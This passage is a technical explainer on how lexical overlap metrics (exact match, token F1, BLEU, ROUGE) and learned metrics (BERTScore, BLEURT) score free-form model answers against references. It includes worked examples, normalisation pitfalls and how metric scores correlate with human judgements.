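# Lexical Overlap Metrics and Learned Metrics for Judging Free-Form Model Answers

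## Scoring a free-form answer against a reference

Lexical overlap metrics and learned metrics automatically score free-form answers, which a language model writes in its own words instead of picking from a list. Both compare the model's answer with a reference answer that people wrote or approved beforehand. Researchers use them because reading the answers themselves is slow, especially when they compare a dozen models on a test that may have thousands of questions.

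The set-up consists of a question, one or more reference answers (many papers say "gold answers"), a candidate answer from the model, and a function that returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives a simple example in which the question is "Where are One Direction from?", the reference answer is "London, England", and the candidate is "One Direction are from London, England". A person would call the candidate correct. Exact match, which requires the two texts to be identical, returns 0, and token F1, which measures the share of words in common, returns 0.5. Neither function takes the question as input, so the extra words lower the score even though they only repeat the question.

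When a question has several reference answers, researchers usually compute token F1 between the candidate and each reference and keep the highest score, as *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes. They may read that score as the quality of the individual answer, or apply a threshold to label the answer right or wrong. Most often, they average the scores across a whole test and rank models by their averages.

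Overlap metrics, such as exact match, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that the candidate and reference share. Learned metrics run both texts through a trained neural network and estimate how close they are in meaning; BERTScore and BLEURT are the main examples here. Researchers largely follow custom in choosing a metric for a given test. The survey of datasets in *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists exact match and token F1 for most collections of short factual questions. It lists ROUGE and BLEU where human editors wrote the reference answers in their own words, and ROUGE alone where answers run to a paragraph.

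These metrics were still in use in 2026, though often in a supporting role. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) computed BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE on 737 free-text legal answers from each of 15 models. To assess legal quality, they relied on a large language model instructed to grade each answer against the reference. BERTScore hardly separated the models, whose averages all fell between 0.699 and 0.717, while their accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. In *CRISS*, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) also reported ROUGE and BERTScore alongside scores from language-model graders when they tested a chatbot for cancer registrars.

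### What people judge

Researchers test a metric by collecting human judgements of the answers it scores and checking how closely the scores follow those judgements, which vary in kind.

Some studies rate answers from 1 to 5. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, had two annotators rate how closely a prediction captured the same information as the reference. For a question about who comes to pick up a package in a film, the reference was "drug dealers" and the model answered "two men". The answer got 5 out of 5 because the plot summary makes clear that the two men are the drug dealers, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.

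A stricter approach is a yes-or-no judgement of answer equivalence. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, showed raters the question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference and the candidate. Raters first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If not, they said whether it would convey at least the same information to the person asking, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added. The relation is one-way, so a candidate that improves on the reference still counts as equivalent. An earlier, shorter question, whether one answer could be used in place of the other, had often caused confusion.

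Kamalloo and colleagues asked annotators to judge, yes or no, whether an answer was factually correct. The annotators saw the question and the answer, did not know whether the answer came from a model or from the list of references, and could use a search engine.

These judgements can differ for the same answer. Kamalloo and colleagues discuss a question about what Beijing was previously called. The reference is "Peking", and a model answered "Jicheng", which is also correct. An annotator with a search engine accepts it, but a rater who has to compare it with "Peking" could reasonably choose "completely different answer". The reverse can happen with questions about the latest series of a television show, where an answer may match an outdated reference perfectly but be wrong today.

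Human judgements also differ in how they treat extra detail. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* showed annotators the reference but asked them to judge whether the response was accurate and met the user's need. Its definition of correctness covered only the part of the response that bore on the question. The equivalence rules of Bulian and colleagues make excessive superfluous information a reason to reject an answer. A metric that penalises long answers would therefore agree somewhat better with equivalence judgements than with correctness judgements.

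Human raters also disagree, which roughly limits how closely a metric can be expected to match their judgments. In the equivalence data, two ratings of the same pair had a 92% chance of agreeing. The two annotators who judged factual correctness differed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

### Correlation coefficients

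Studies usually express agreement as a correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Three coefficients are common, and a made-up example with five answers shows how they differ.

| Answer | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 0.3 |
| E | 5 | 0.9 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the metric scores, y for the ratings and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is

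r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Here that is 1.70 / √(0.388 × 10), or 0.86.

Spearman's ρ uses only ranks. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. C and D have swapped places, each moving one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. Five answers form ten pairs. The metric and people order nine of them the same way and one (C and D) the opposite way, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

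The three results describe the same data, so a Kendall figure of 0.80 in one paper is not worse than a Spearman figure of 0.90 in another. If E's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, Pearson's r rises to 0.90 because the points now lie closer to a straight line, while the Spearman and Kendall figures stay the same.

Ties need some care, since exact match produces almost nothing else. Suppose it gives E a 1 and the other four answers a 0. The version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties, τ-b, divides by

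√((C + D + Tx)(C + D + Ty)),

where C and D are now the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite order, and Tx and Ty the numbers of pairs tied only on the metric or only on the human side. There are four pairs in the same order, none in opposite order and six tied on the metric, which gives 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63. Exact match has put no pair in the wrong order; it loses points because it cannot tell A from D. When the human judgement is itself a yes or no, many studies skip correlation and report accuracy, the share of answers on which the metric's label and the human label coincide.

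### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

A metric's correlation with human judgment also depends on whether it is computed over individual answers or over models. Item-level agreement is the extent to which better answers get higher scores, while system-level agreement is the extent to which average scores rank models in the order that people would.

A hypothetical metric reproduces the human score exactly, except that it deducts 0.3 from every long answer. Models A and B write short answers, and model C writes only long ones. Each model answers three questions.

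| Model | Human scores | Metric scores | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Within each of the three models, the metric orders the answers perfectly, with a correlation of 1.0. But its average scores rank model C last, while people rank it first, and the Pearson correlation between the models' averages is −0.5. Pooling all nine answers gives a correlation of 0.70. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these groupings in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, using "item level" for the average of the separate correlations within each model and "global level" for the pooled correlation. Other authors are less careful to say which grouping they used.

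In practice, metrics often show the opposite pattern, judging individual answers poorly but models better. Gao and colleagues averaged results over datasets of summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. They included no question answering, so the numbers do not carry over directly. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.60 at system level and −0.02 within models. ROUGE-L was similar, at 0.53 and −0.03. Averaging over many answers helps every metric at system level because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it does not remove an error that always affects the same model, like the deduction of 0.3.

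System-level figures have their own weakness, because they rest on few data points. Each dataset in that study had between 5 and 16 systems. The researchers split the data in half at random and ranked the metrics on each half. Of the twelve measures they compared, the system-level Spearman and Kendall correlations gave the least stable rankings.

According to *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), BLEU and ROUGE were originally validated at system level, on translation and summarization. Good results there were evidence about how well the metrics rank translation or summarization systems, but little evidence about whether they can tell if a single answer to a question is right. In their question-answering work, Chen and colleagues took the answers for each dataset from one model, so their correlations cannot show whether a metric would rank several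 models correctly. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (2018) covers both the system level and the answer level, with ratings from 1 to 5 for five systems' answers to 500 questions.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested 20 models on filling gaps in stories. With moderately detailed instructions, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 3.99 out of 5 for quality, while a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 3.76. The order reversed on the average of five automatic metrics, including BERTScore and ROUGE-1, where DeepSeek scored 0.375 and Gemma 0.337. However, the quality scores came from a language-model grader, whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of two people on a sample.

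### The effect of removing exact matches

Some of the best-known studies left out every answer that was identical to a reference. Chen and colleagues did so to test how metrics perform when string matching cannot help. Bulian and colleagues also sent raters only the candidates that matched no reference, and the raters judged 55% of the candidate-reference pairs equivalent.

Metrics agree with people less often on answers that don't exactly match the reference. An exact match gets full marks from token F1, and people nearly always judge it right, so including these answers raises the agreement measured on a whole test set. The equivalence data can be used to estimate by how much. Luke, one of the question-answering models in that study, matched a reference exactly on 89.8% of the questions. On its other answers, labels from token F1 agreed with people 74.6% of the time, and labels from BEM,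 a classifier trained on such human judgements, agreed 89.5% of the time. If people accept all the exact matches, agreement over the whole set is roughly 97% for token F1 and 99% for BEM, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to less than 2. Agreement for exact match itself rises from 41% to about 94%. The estimate is rough because the published percentages count pairs of candidate and reference, and one candidate can appear in several pairs.

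Correlations are also lower because removing the exact matches cuts off the top of the rating scale. In one dataset Chen and colleagues used, about 400 of the 500 remaining predictions had a rating of 1, leaving few differences in rating for a metric to detect.

Which figure is more useful depends on the models being scored. For a system that copies short phrases out of a passage, most answers may be exact matches, and the whole-set figure describes what a user of the metric will see. Exact matches are rare for a model that writes full sentences, so the lower figure, from data without exact matches, is probably the better guide. In the tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, for example, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, matched a reference on only 12.6% of questions when it had no examples to imitate.

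Other choices of data also affect how well a metric appears to match human judgement. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) tested ROUGE-L on questions from SQuAD, a collection about Wikipedia passages. Its Pearson correlation with human judgement was 0.56 for answer pairs that shared words and 0.10 for pairs that shared none. A metric's accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are correct. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, people accepted 961 of 1,200 responses, so a rule that marked every response correct would have matched their judgements 80% of the time. On the equivalence pairs of Bulian and colleagues, the same rule would have matched 55% of the time.

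## How exact match, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE are computed

### Normalisation

Before computing an overlap metric, a program cleans the model's answer and the reference answer and splits them into tokens. Many question-answering studies copy the cleaning rules of *SQuAD*, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote its questions and highlighted each answer in the passage, so most reference answers are short, such as a name, a date or a noun phrase.

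The official scoring script, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, works in this order:

1. It changes all letters to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation marks.
3. It deletes "a", "an" and "the" wherever they stand as separate words.
4. It reduces runs of spaces to one space and trims the ends.

The text is then split at the spaces. "The Gospel of Luke." becomes "gospel of luke", and trivial differences of style no longer matter.

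Some of the deletions change the answer, though. The script removes punctuation without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and doesn't match "s block", a mismatch that Kamalloo and colleagues found among answers people had accepted. It also removes decimal points, which makes "1.5 million" and "15 million" identical. And it deletes the letter A as if it were the article "a", so "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin".

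### Exact match and containment match

Exact match is 1 if the normalised candidate is identical to at least one normalised reference, and 0 otherwise. The SQuAD script counts a missing answer as 0, averages the scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. Its normalisation lowercases text and removes articles, so "vitamin" is an exact match for "vitamin A".

Containment match is more lenient than exact match, scoring 1 if a normalised reference appears anywhere in the normalised candidate. "One Direction are from London, England" passes against "London, England", though it scores 0 on exact match. "It was not 1995" also passes against "1995", because text outside the match doesn't affect the score.

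A simple implementation of containment matches characters rather than whole tokens, so it finds the reference "men" inside the candidate "women". The Python package llmp is looser still and accepts a candidate if either string contains the other. Bulian and colleagues discuss a SQuAD question about what is typical of the weather in Southern California, apart from many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain", which omits the essential word "infrequent". Ordinary containment rejects this candidate, but the two-way version accepts it.

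### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares some tokens with the reference. Let c be the number of tokens in the candidate, r the number in the reference and m the number they share. If a token occurs several times, the smaller of its counts in the two texts is added to m. Precision is m/c, recall is m/r, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2m/(c + r). Word order does not affect the score.

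Precision is the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the candidate:

precision = m/c, recall = m/r.

F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r).

With several references, the highest score counts. Token F1 is 0 if the candidate and reference share no tokens. If the reference is the single letter "A", say for a blood type, and the candidate is also "A", normalisation removes the letter as an article and leaves both texts empty. The candidate then gets an exact match of 1 and a token F1 of 0.

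Bulian and colleagues give several example pairs from SQuAD. In one, a model was asked what types of teachers are retiring the most and answered "secondary school", while the reference is "secondary school teachers". Here c = 2, r = 3 and m = 2, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The candidate loses a fifth of the credit even though it is as good as the reference, since the question already mentions teachers.

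Another question is how NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems, are commonly believed to relate. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP", which is about a different pair of classes. After normalisation both have six tokens, and they share "is", "not", "equal", "to" and "np". F1 is 10/12, or 0.83, so this wrong answer scores slightly higher than "secondary school". If the script replaced the hyphen with a space, the reference would have seven tokens and F1 would be 10/13, or 0.77.

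For the question of whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, the reference is "Napoleon's" and the candidate is "Napoleon". The script turns the reference into "napoleons", which doesn't match the candidate's "napoleon", so m = 0 and F1 is 0. A tokeniser that splits at the apostrophe would turn the reference into "napoleon" and "s", and F1 would be 2/3.

The pair "tip A" and "tip B" comes from ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects whose questions usually offer two options. Each answer has two tokens and they share one, so token F1 should be 2/4, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues report 0.66 because the SQuAD script deletes the "a" in "tip A" as an article. That leaves one token against two, and 2 · 1/(1 + 2) is 0.67. The wrong answer scores higher because the script removes the letter that made it wrong. The same deletion gives a model full marks for answering only "tip" when the reference is "tip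 A".

### How length dilutes token F1

Extra words in the candidate lower precision, whether or not they are true. Kamalloo and colleagues cite the correct answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the reference is "1995". Without "the", the candidate has seven tokens and shares one with the reference. Recall is 1, precision is 1/7, and F1 is 2/(7 + 1), or 0.25.

In general, a candidate that contains the whole reference scores 2r/(c + r). For a one-word reference, that is 0.67 when the candidate has two tokens, 0.5 when it has three and 0.1 when it has nineteen. A longer reference gives a higher score for a candidate of the same length. If the list of references also included "in 1995", the Michael Jordan sentence would score 2 · 2/(7 + 2), or 0.44, even though that reference adds no information.

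The penalty applies even if the extra words improve the answer. In one example, the question is why Warsaw's flora is rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and a model's answer was "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". Bulian and colleagues consider the model's answer better than the reference, but its token F1 is 2/12, or 0.17, under the SQuAD script, which removes articles. They report 0.14, which is 2/14, the score if both occurrences of "the" are kept. Published scores for the same pair can therefore differ slightly because of normalisation alone.

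### ROUGE

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) presented a family of metrics that measure how much of a human-written summary reappears in an automatic one. Even a simple evaluation by hand would have taken over 3,000 hours for one large annual comparison of summarization systems.

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. With one reference, it is

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference.

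ROUGE-1, which counts single tokens, is therefore m/r, the recall half of token F1. Many later users report an F-measure under the same name, which for ROUGE-1 is again 2m/(c + r). The two scores can differ greatly for long answers. The sentence about Michael Jordan has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1 against "1995". ROUGE normally keeps articles, so the candidate has eight tokens and its F-measure is 2/9, or 0.22. An answer that listed every year of the century would also have a recall of 1. Lin's test data limited this problem because the summaries had target lengths of between about 10 and 400 words.

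ROUGE-L takes some account of word order. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other tokens in between. If L is its length, then

recall = L/r, precision = L/c, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) · recall · precision / (recall + β² · precision).

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. When β = 1, the formula reduces to 2L/(c + r). For the summarisation data, Lin set β so high that only recall counted, while *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* used β = 1.2.

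Lin illustrates the effect of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of four tokens with it, so both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.75. The first candidate keeps the reference's word order, so their longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" and its ROUGE-L is 3/4. The second candidate swaps "police" and "the gunman", which shortens the longest common subsequence to "the gunman" and lowers ROUGE-L to 2/4. Token F1 ignores word order, so "the gunman killed police" would score a perfect 1.0 because it contains exactly the same words as the reference.

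Software packages differ in how they handle punctuation and multiple references. By default, TorchMetrics replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space, according to its *ROUGE Score* documentation. This splits "Napoleon's" into two tokens, so "Napoleon" scores 0.67 where the SQuAD script gave 0. Lin's definition takes the best score over the references, but the original package leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among the rest and averages the results. If a candidate scores 1.0 against one of two references and 0.5 against the other, the definition gives 1.0 and the package gives 0.75. Lin used the leave-one-out procedure so that human summaries, which also had to serve as references, could be scored on the same terms as the systems' summaries.

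### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wanted a quick score that developers could use to check whether the previous day's change to a translation system had helped. They assumed that the closer a translation is to a professional human one, the better it is.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repetition easily inflates plain precision. The candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every word in it occurs there. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip each n-gram's count at the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in that reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

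The usual version, BLEU-4, computes clipped precisions p₁ to p₄ for sequences of one to four tokens and takes their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. It has no recall term, because with several references a good translation should use only one of the possible wordings. Without some other check, very short candidates would score well. "Of the" has perfect precision for both single words and pairs if a reference contains that phrase. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty:

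BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c),

BLEU-4 = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

Here r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate. For the candidate "of the" and a 16-word reference, BP is e^(−7), or about 0.001.

The answer "P is not equal to NP" matches the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP" on 5 of 6 single tokens, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 four-token sequences ("is not equal to"). The product of these fractions is 1/12. Both texts have six tokens, so BP is 1, and BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 1/12, or about 0.54.

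Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the n-gram matches and totals over all sentences before dividing, and computes one brevity penalty from the summed lengths. They warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgement, and gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". Scores also depend on the number of references, so they aren't comparable between tests that use different numbers. The same human translator scored 0.35 with four references and 0.26 with two.

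### BLEU-4 on answers shorter than four tokens

A text of c tokens contains c − 3 four-token sequences, so an answer of three tokens or fewer contains none. If the candidate and reference are both "Peking", the single-token precision is 1/1, but the precisions for sequences of two, three and four tokens are 0/0, which is undefined. If the software treats these as 0, the product of the four precisions is 0, and the answer gets the lowest possible BLEU score despite matching the reference exactly.

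Longer answers can also score 0 on BLEU. Chen and Cherry (2014) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* that a single precision of 0 makes the whole score 0, however many shorter sequences match. They compared seven smoothing methods, which replace the zeros with small positive values or otherwise adjust the counts. All seven improved agreement with human judgement on single translated sentences, though agreement remained low.

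Translated sentences usually contain some four-word sequences, even if none match the reference. One-word answers contain none, so their scores depend on how the software handles the missing lengths. In sacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, a widely used implementation with a scale of 0 to 100, "Peking" against "Peking" scores 0 by default, even with the default smoothing. The program stops at the first sequence length that the candidate is too short to contain, and the remaining precisions stay at 0. An option called effective order leaves these lengths out of the average, which raises the score to 100. sacreBLEU recommends this option for single sentences but leaves it off by default.

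The code in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, behaves differently again. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, set the denominator of an undefined precision to 1, and the smoothing method then determines the score:

| Setting in NLTK | BLEU-4 of a perfect one-word answer |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.00 |
| Put 0.1 in place of each zero count | 0.18 |
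| Halve the substitute count at each further zero | 0.35 |
| Add 1 to matches and totals for sequences of two or more | 0.59 |
| Adjust the weights to the answer's length | 1.00 |

Adding 1 to the n-gram counts gives a perfect one-token answer 0.59 in NLTK but 100, the maximum, in sacreBLEU. The answer is too short to contain any longer n-grams. SacreBLEU sets their total to 0 before adding 1, which gives a precision of 1/1, while NLTK sets it to 1, which gives 1/2. Smoothing can also favour longer answers. If 0.1 replaces each zero, perfect answers of one, two, three and four tokens score 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1.00. A model could therefore appear to improve only because the test contained longer names.

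BLEU-1 avoids the problem by using only single tokens. "Peking" scores 1, and "secondary school" scores e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, because its precision is perfect but it is one token shorter than the reference.

The metrics give quite different results on the five pairs from earlier. Exact match is 0 for all five. The ROUGE-L column uses β = 1, keeps articles and replaces punctuation with spaces. BLEU-4 uses no smoothing.

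| Candidate | Reference | Right? | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secondary school | secondary school teachers | yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| P is not equal to NP | NP is not equal to co-NP | no | 0 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Napoleon | Napoleon's | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| tip A | tip B | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 1995 | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |

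The only answer with a BLEU-4 score above 0 is wrong. Researchers picked these examples to show failures, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

### An early adaptation to yes-or-no and entity answers

By 2018, reading tests with free-form answers had adopted BLEU and ROUGE-L. One of these tests was DuReader, a Chinese test in which 36.2% of the questions asked for a yes-or-no opinion or for entities such as names, dates and numbers. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* gives the example of two sentences, one stating that radiation from wireless routers "has an impact on people" and the other that it "has no impact on people". In English each sentence has ten words, and nine match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.9 even though the answers are opposites.

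The proposed remedy was a bonus for matching the key part of the answer. For yes-or-no questions, each reference and candidate is labelled "Yes", "No" or "Depends". The adapted BLEU counts the n-grams that the candidate shares with references of the same label, multiplies this count by a weight α, and adds the result to both the numerator and the denominator of the precision. For example, the candidate "Skipping rope is an aerobic exercise", labelled "Yes", has six pairs of adjacent tokens, counting the full stop as a token. Four of these pairs occur in the references, including three in a reference also labelled "Yes". With α = 1, precision rises from 4/6 to (4 + 3)/(6 + 3), or from 0.67 to 0.78. ROUGE-L gets a similar bonus based on the longest common subsequence.

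However, a bonus cannot lower a score. If the routers' "no impact" answer is labeled "No" and the reference is labeled "Yes", the answer gets no bonus and keeps its score of 0.9.

For entity questions, the bonus is based on a list of entities from the reference and has its own weight, β. In one example, the question is how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China. The candidate answer, that Qin unified China in 221 BC after a war "which lasted ten years", has a ROUGE-L of 0.45. Cutting the clause about the ten years removes the answer but raises the score to a little over 0.5, because the text is shorter. The bonus helps the complete answer, but the entity list also includes "221 BC", so the truncated answer gets a bonus too. According to the paper, the complete answer scores higher only if β exceeds 2.6, and the main experiments used 1.

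Even so, the entity bonus raised the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of individual answers from 0.49 to 0.62. The yes-or-no bonus raised it only to 0.54, and it requires each model to submit an opinion label along with its answer.

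## How BERTScore and BLEURT are computed

Overlap metrics give no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first candidate repeats "people like" and the second repeats only "cars".

BERTScore and BLEURT address this with BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a large amount of text, or with one of its successors. BERTScore uses the network to measure how similar individual tokens are, then computes precision, recall and F1 much as token F1 does. BLEURT runs both texts through the network together and returns a single score. Its developers trained it to match human ratings of translations.

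### BERTScore

The computation has four steps:

1. A program splits the reference and the candidate into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.
2. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different one in "river bank" than in "bank loan".
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token.
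4. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is

s(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|).

It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let i run over the r tokens of the reference and j over the c tokens of the candidate. Then

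recall = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j),

precision = (1/c) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j),

and F1 is again their harmonic mean.

If s were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, BERTScore would be the same as token F1 except in how it counts repeated tokens. BERTScore lets several tokens match the same partner, whereas token F1 uses each token only once. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure that looks for the best overall matching between the two texts, but it did not consistently improve agreement with human judgments. With several references, they keep the highest score, as is usual for token F1.

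The pair "tip A" and "tip B" shows how a wrong answer can get a high score. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Candidate token | Similarity to "tip" | Similarity to "B" |
|---|---|---|
| tip | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The reference is "tip B". Its token "tip" matches the candidate's "tip" with a similarity of 0.98, and "B" matches "A" with 0.84, so recall is (0.98 + 0.84)/2, or 0.91. Matching the candidate's tokens to the reference gives the same pairs, so precision and F1 are also 0.91. This is well above the pair's token F1 because the similarity between "A" and "B" counts toward BERTScore.

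#### Weighting by rarity

An optional weighting makes rare tokens count for more. If the test has M references, the weight of a token w is its inverse document frequency,

idf(w) = −log(number of references containing w / M).

Recall then becomes a weighted average over the reference's tokens, and precision a weighted average over the candidate's. Suppose every reference in a test contains "tip", half also contain "A", and the other half contain "B". With natural logarithms, "tip" gets a weight of 0, and "A" and "B" each get 0.69. Only the similarity of 0.84 counts, so the wrong answer's F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.84.

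Rare words are not always the most important ones. In references that are full sentences, "not" is fairly common and gets a low weight, even where it decides the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little on translations and sometimes did not, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

#### Choice of model and layer

BERTScore works with many networks, and its scores depend on which one a researcher picks. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve and recommend RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer successor of BERT, for English. Each layer produces its own set of embeddings, and they use those from the 17th. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers, they use those from the 9th.

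Zhang and colleagues chose the layers by checking which agreed best with human ratings of translations from 2016. Agreement fell clearly in the last few layers of every model. Human ratings therefore influenced the recommended settings, although BERTScore's network was not trained on them. In an appendix, they recommend a version of RoBERTa-large that was also trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. This version often agreed better with people.

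BERTScore results from different models or layers are not comparable. The software labels each result with the model, the layer, the version number and whether it used rarity weights.

### Rescaling BERTScore

BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's developers, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because networks arrange embeddings in a way that leaves even unrelated tokens pointing in broadly similar directions. Step 4 raises scores further because it keeps only the best match for each token.

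To make the numbers easier to read, the developers rescale them. They pair random sentences from a large collection of web text and compute the average BERTScore of these unrelated pairs. This average is the baseline b, and a raw score x becomes

(x − b)/(1 − b).

An unrelated pair now scores about 0 and an identical pair still scores 1. The documentation of *bert-score 0.3.13*, the developers' software package, includes an example in which an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.831 for English with RoBERTa-large. The same baseline spreads other scores as follows:

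| Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.91 ("tip A" in the invented example) | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

A published BERTScore of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without the settings. With this model, a rescaled 0.70 means the texts are close, while a raw 0.70 would be far below the average for random sentence pairs.

Rescaling is a linear transformation, so it leaves the order of the answers and their correlation with human ratings unchanged and does not make the metric more accurate. Any threshold has to be rescaled too, since 0.90 on the raw scale corresponds to 0.41 on the rescaled one.

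The baseline also comes from whole sentences. Unrelated answers of one or two words may have a different average score, so a rescaled score of 0 might not mean "unrelated" for them.

### BLEURT

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains a network to predict the rating a person would give the candidate. It feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT as one sequence, so the network can compare them internally, whereas BERTScore encodes them separately and then compares their tokens by a fixed formula.

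BERT produces a vector for every token and one more for a special marker at the start of the sequence. BLEURT uses only the marker's vector, v, and computes

score = w · v + a.

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant a and BERT itself to minimise the average squared difference between the score and the human rating. For example, if people rated a translation 0.8 and the network returns 0.5, that pair adds 0.09 to the sum being averaged.

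The network goes through three stages of training. The first is BERT's ordinary training on hidden words, which involves no ratings at all.

For the second stage, Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies. They replaced some words with BERT's own guesses, translated passages into another language and back, and deleted words at random. The resulting pairs range from good paraphrases to damaged text. No person rated them. Instead, the network had to predict several kinds of automatically generated target for each pair:

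- the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore
- how likely a translation model would be to turn one text into the other by way of French or German
- whether the original implies the altered copy, contradicts it or does neither, according to another BERT model
- whether the copy came from translating the passage and back

BLEURT thus learned partly by predicting the scores of older metrics. When Sellam and colleagues tried the targets one at a time, BERTScore, the implication labels and the translation probabilities improved the final metric, while BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. The researchers kept every target anyway, in case BLEU or ROUGE helped on other tasks.

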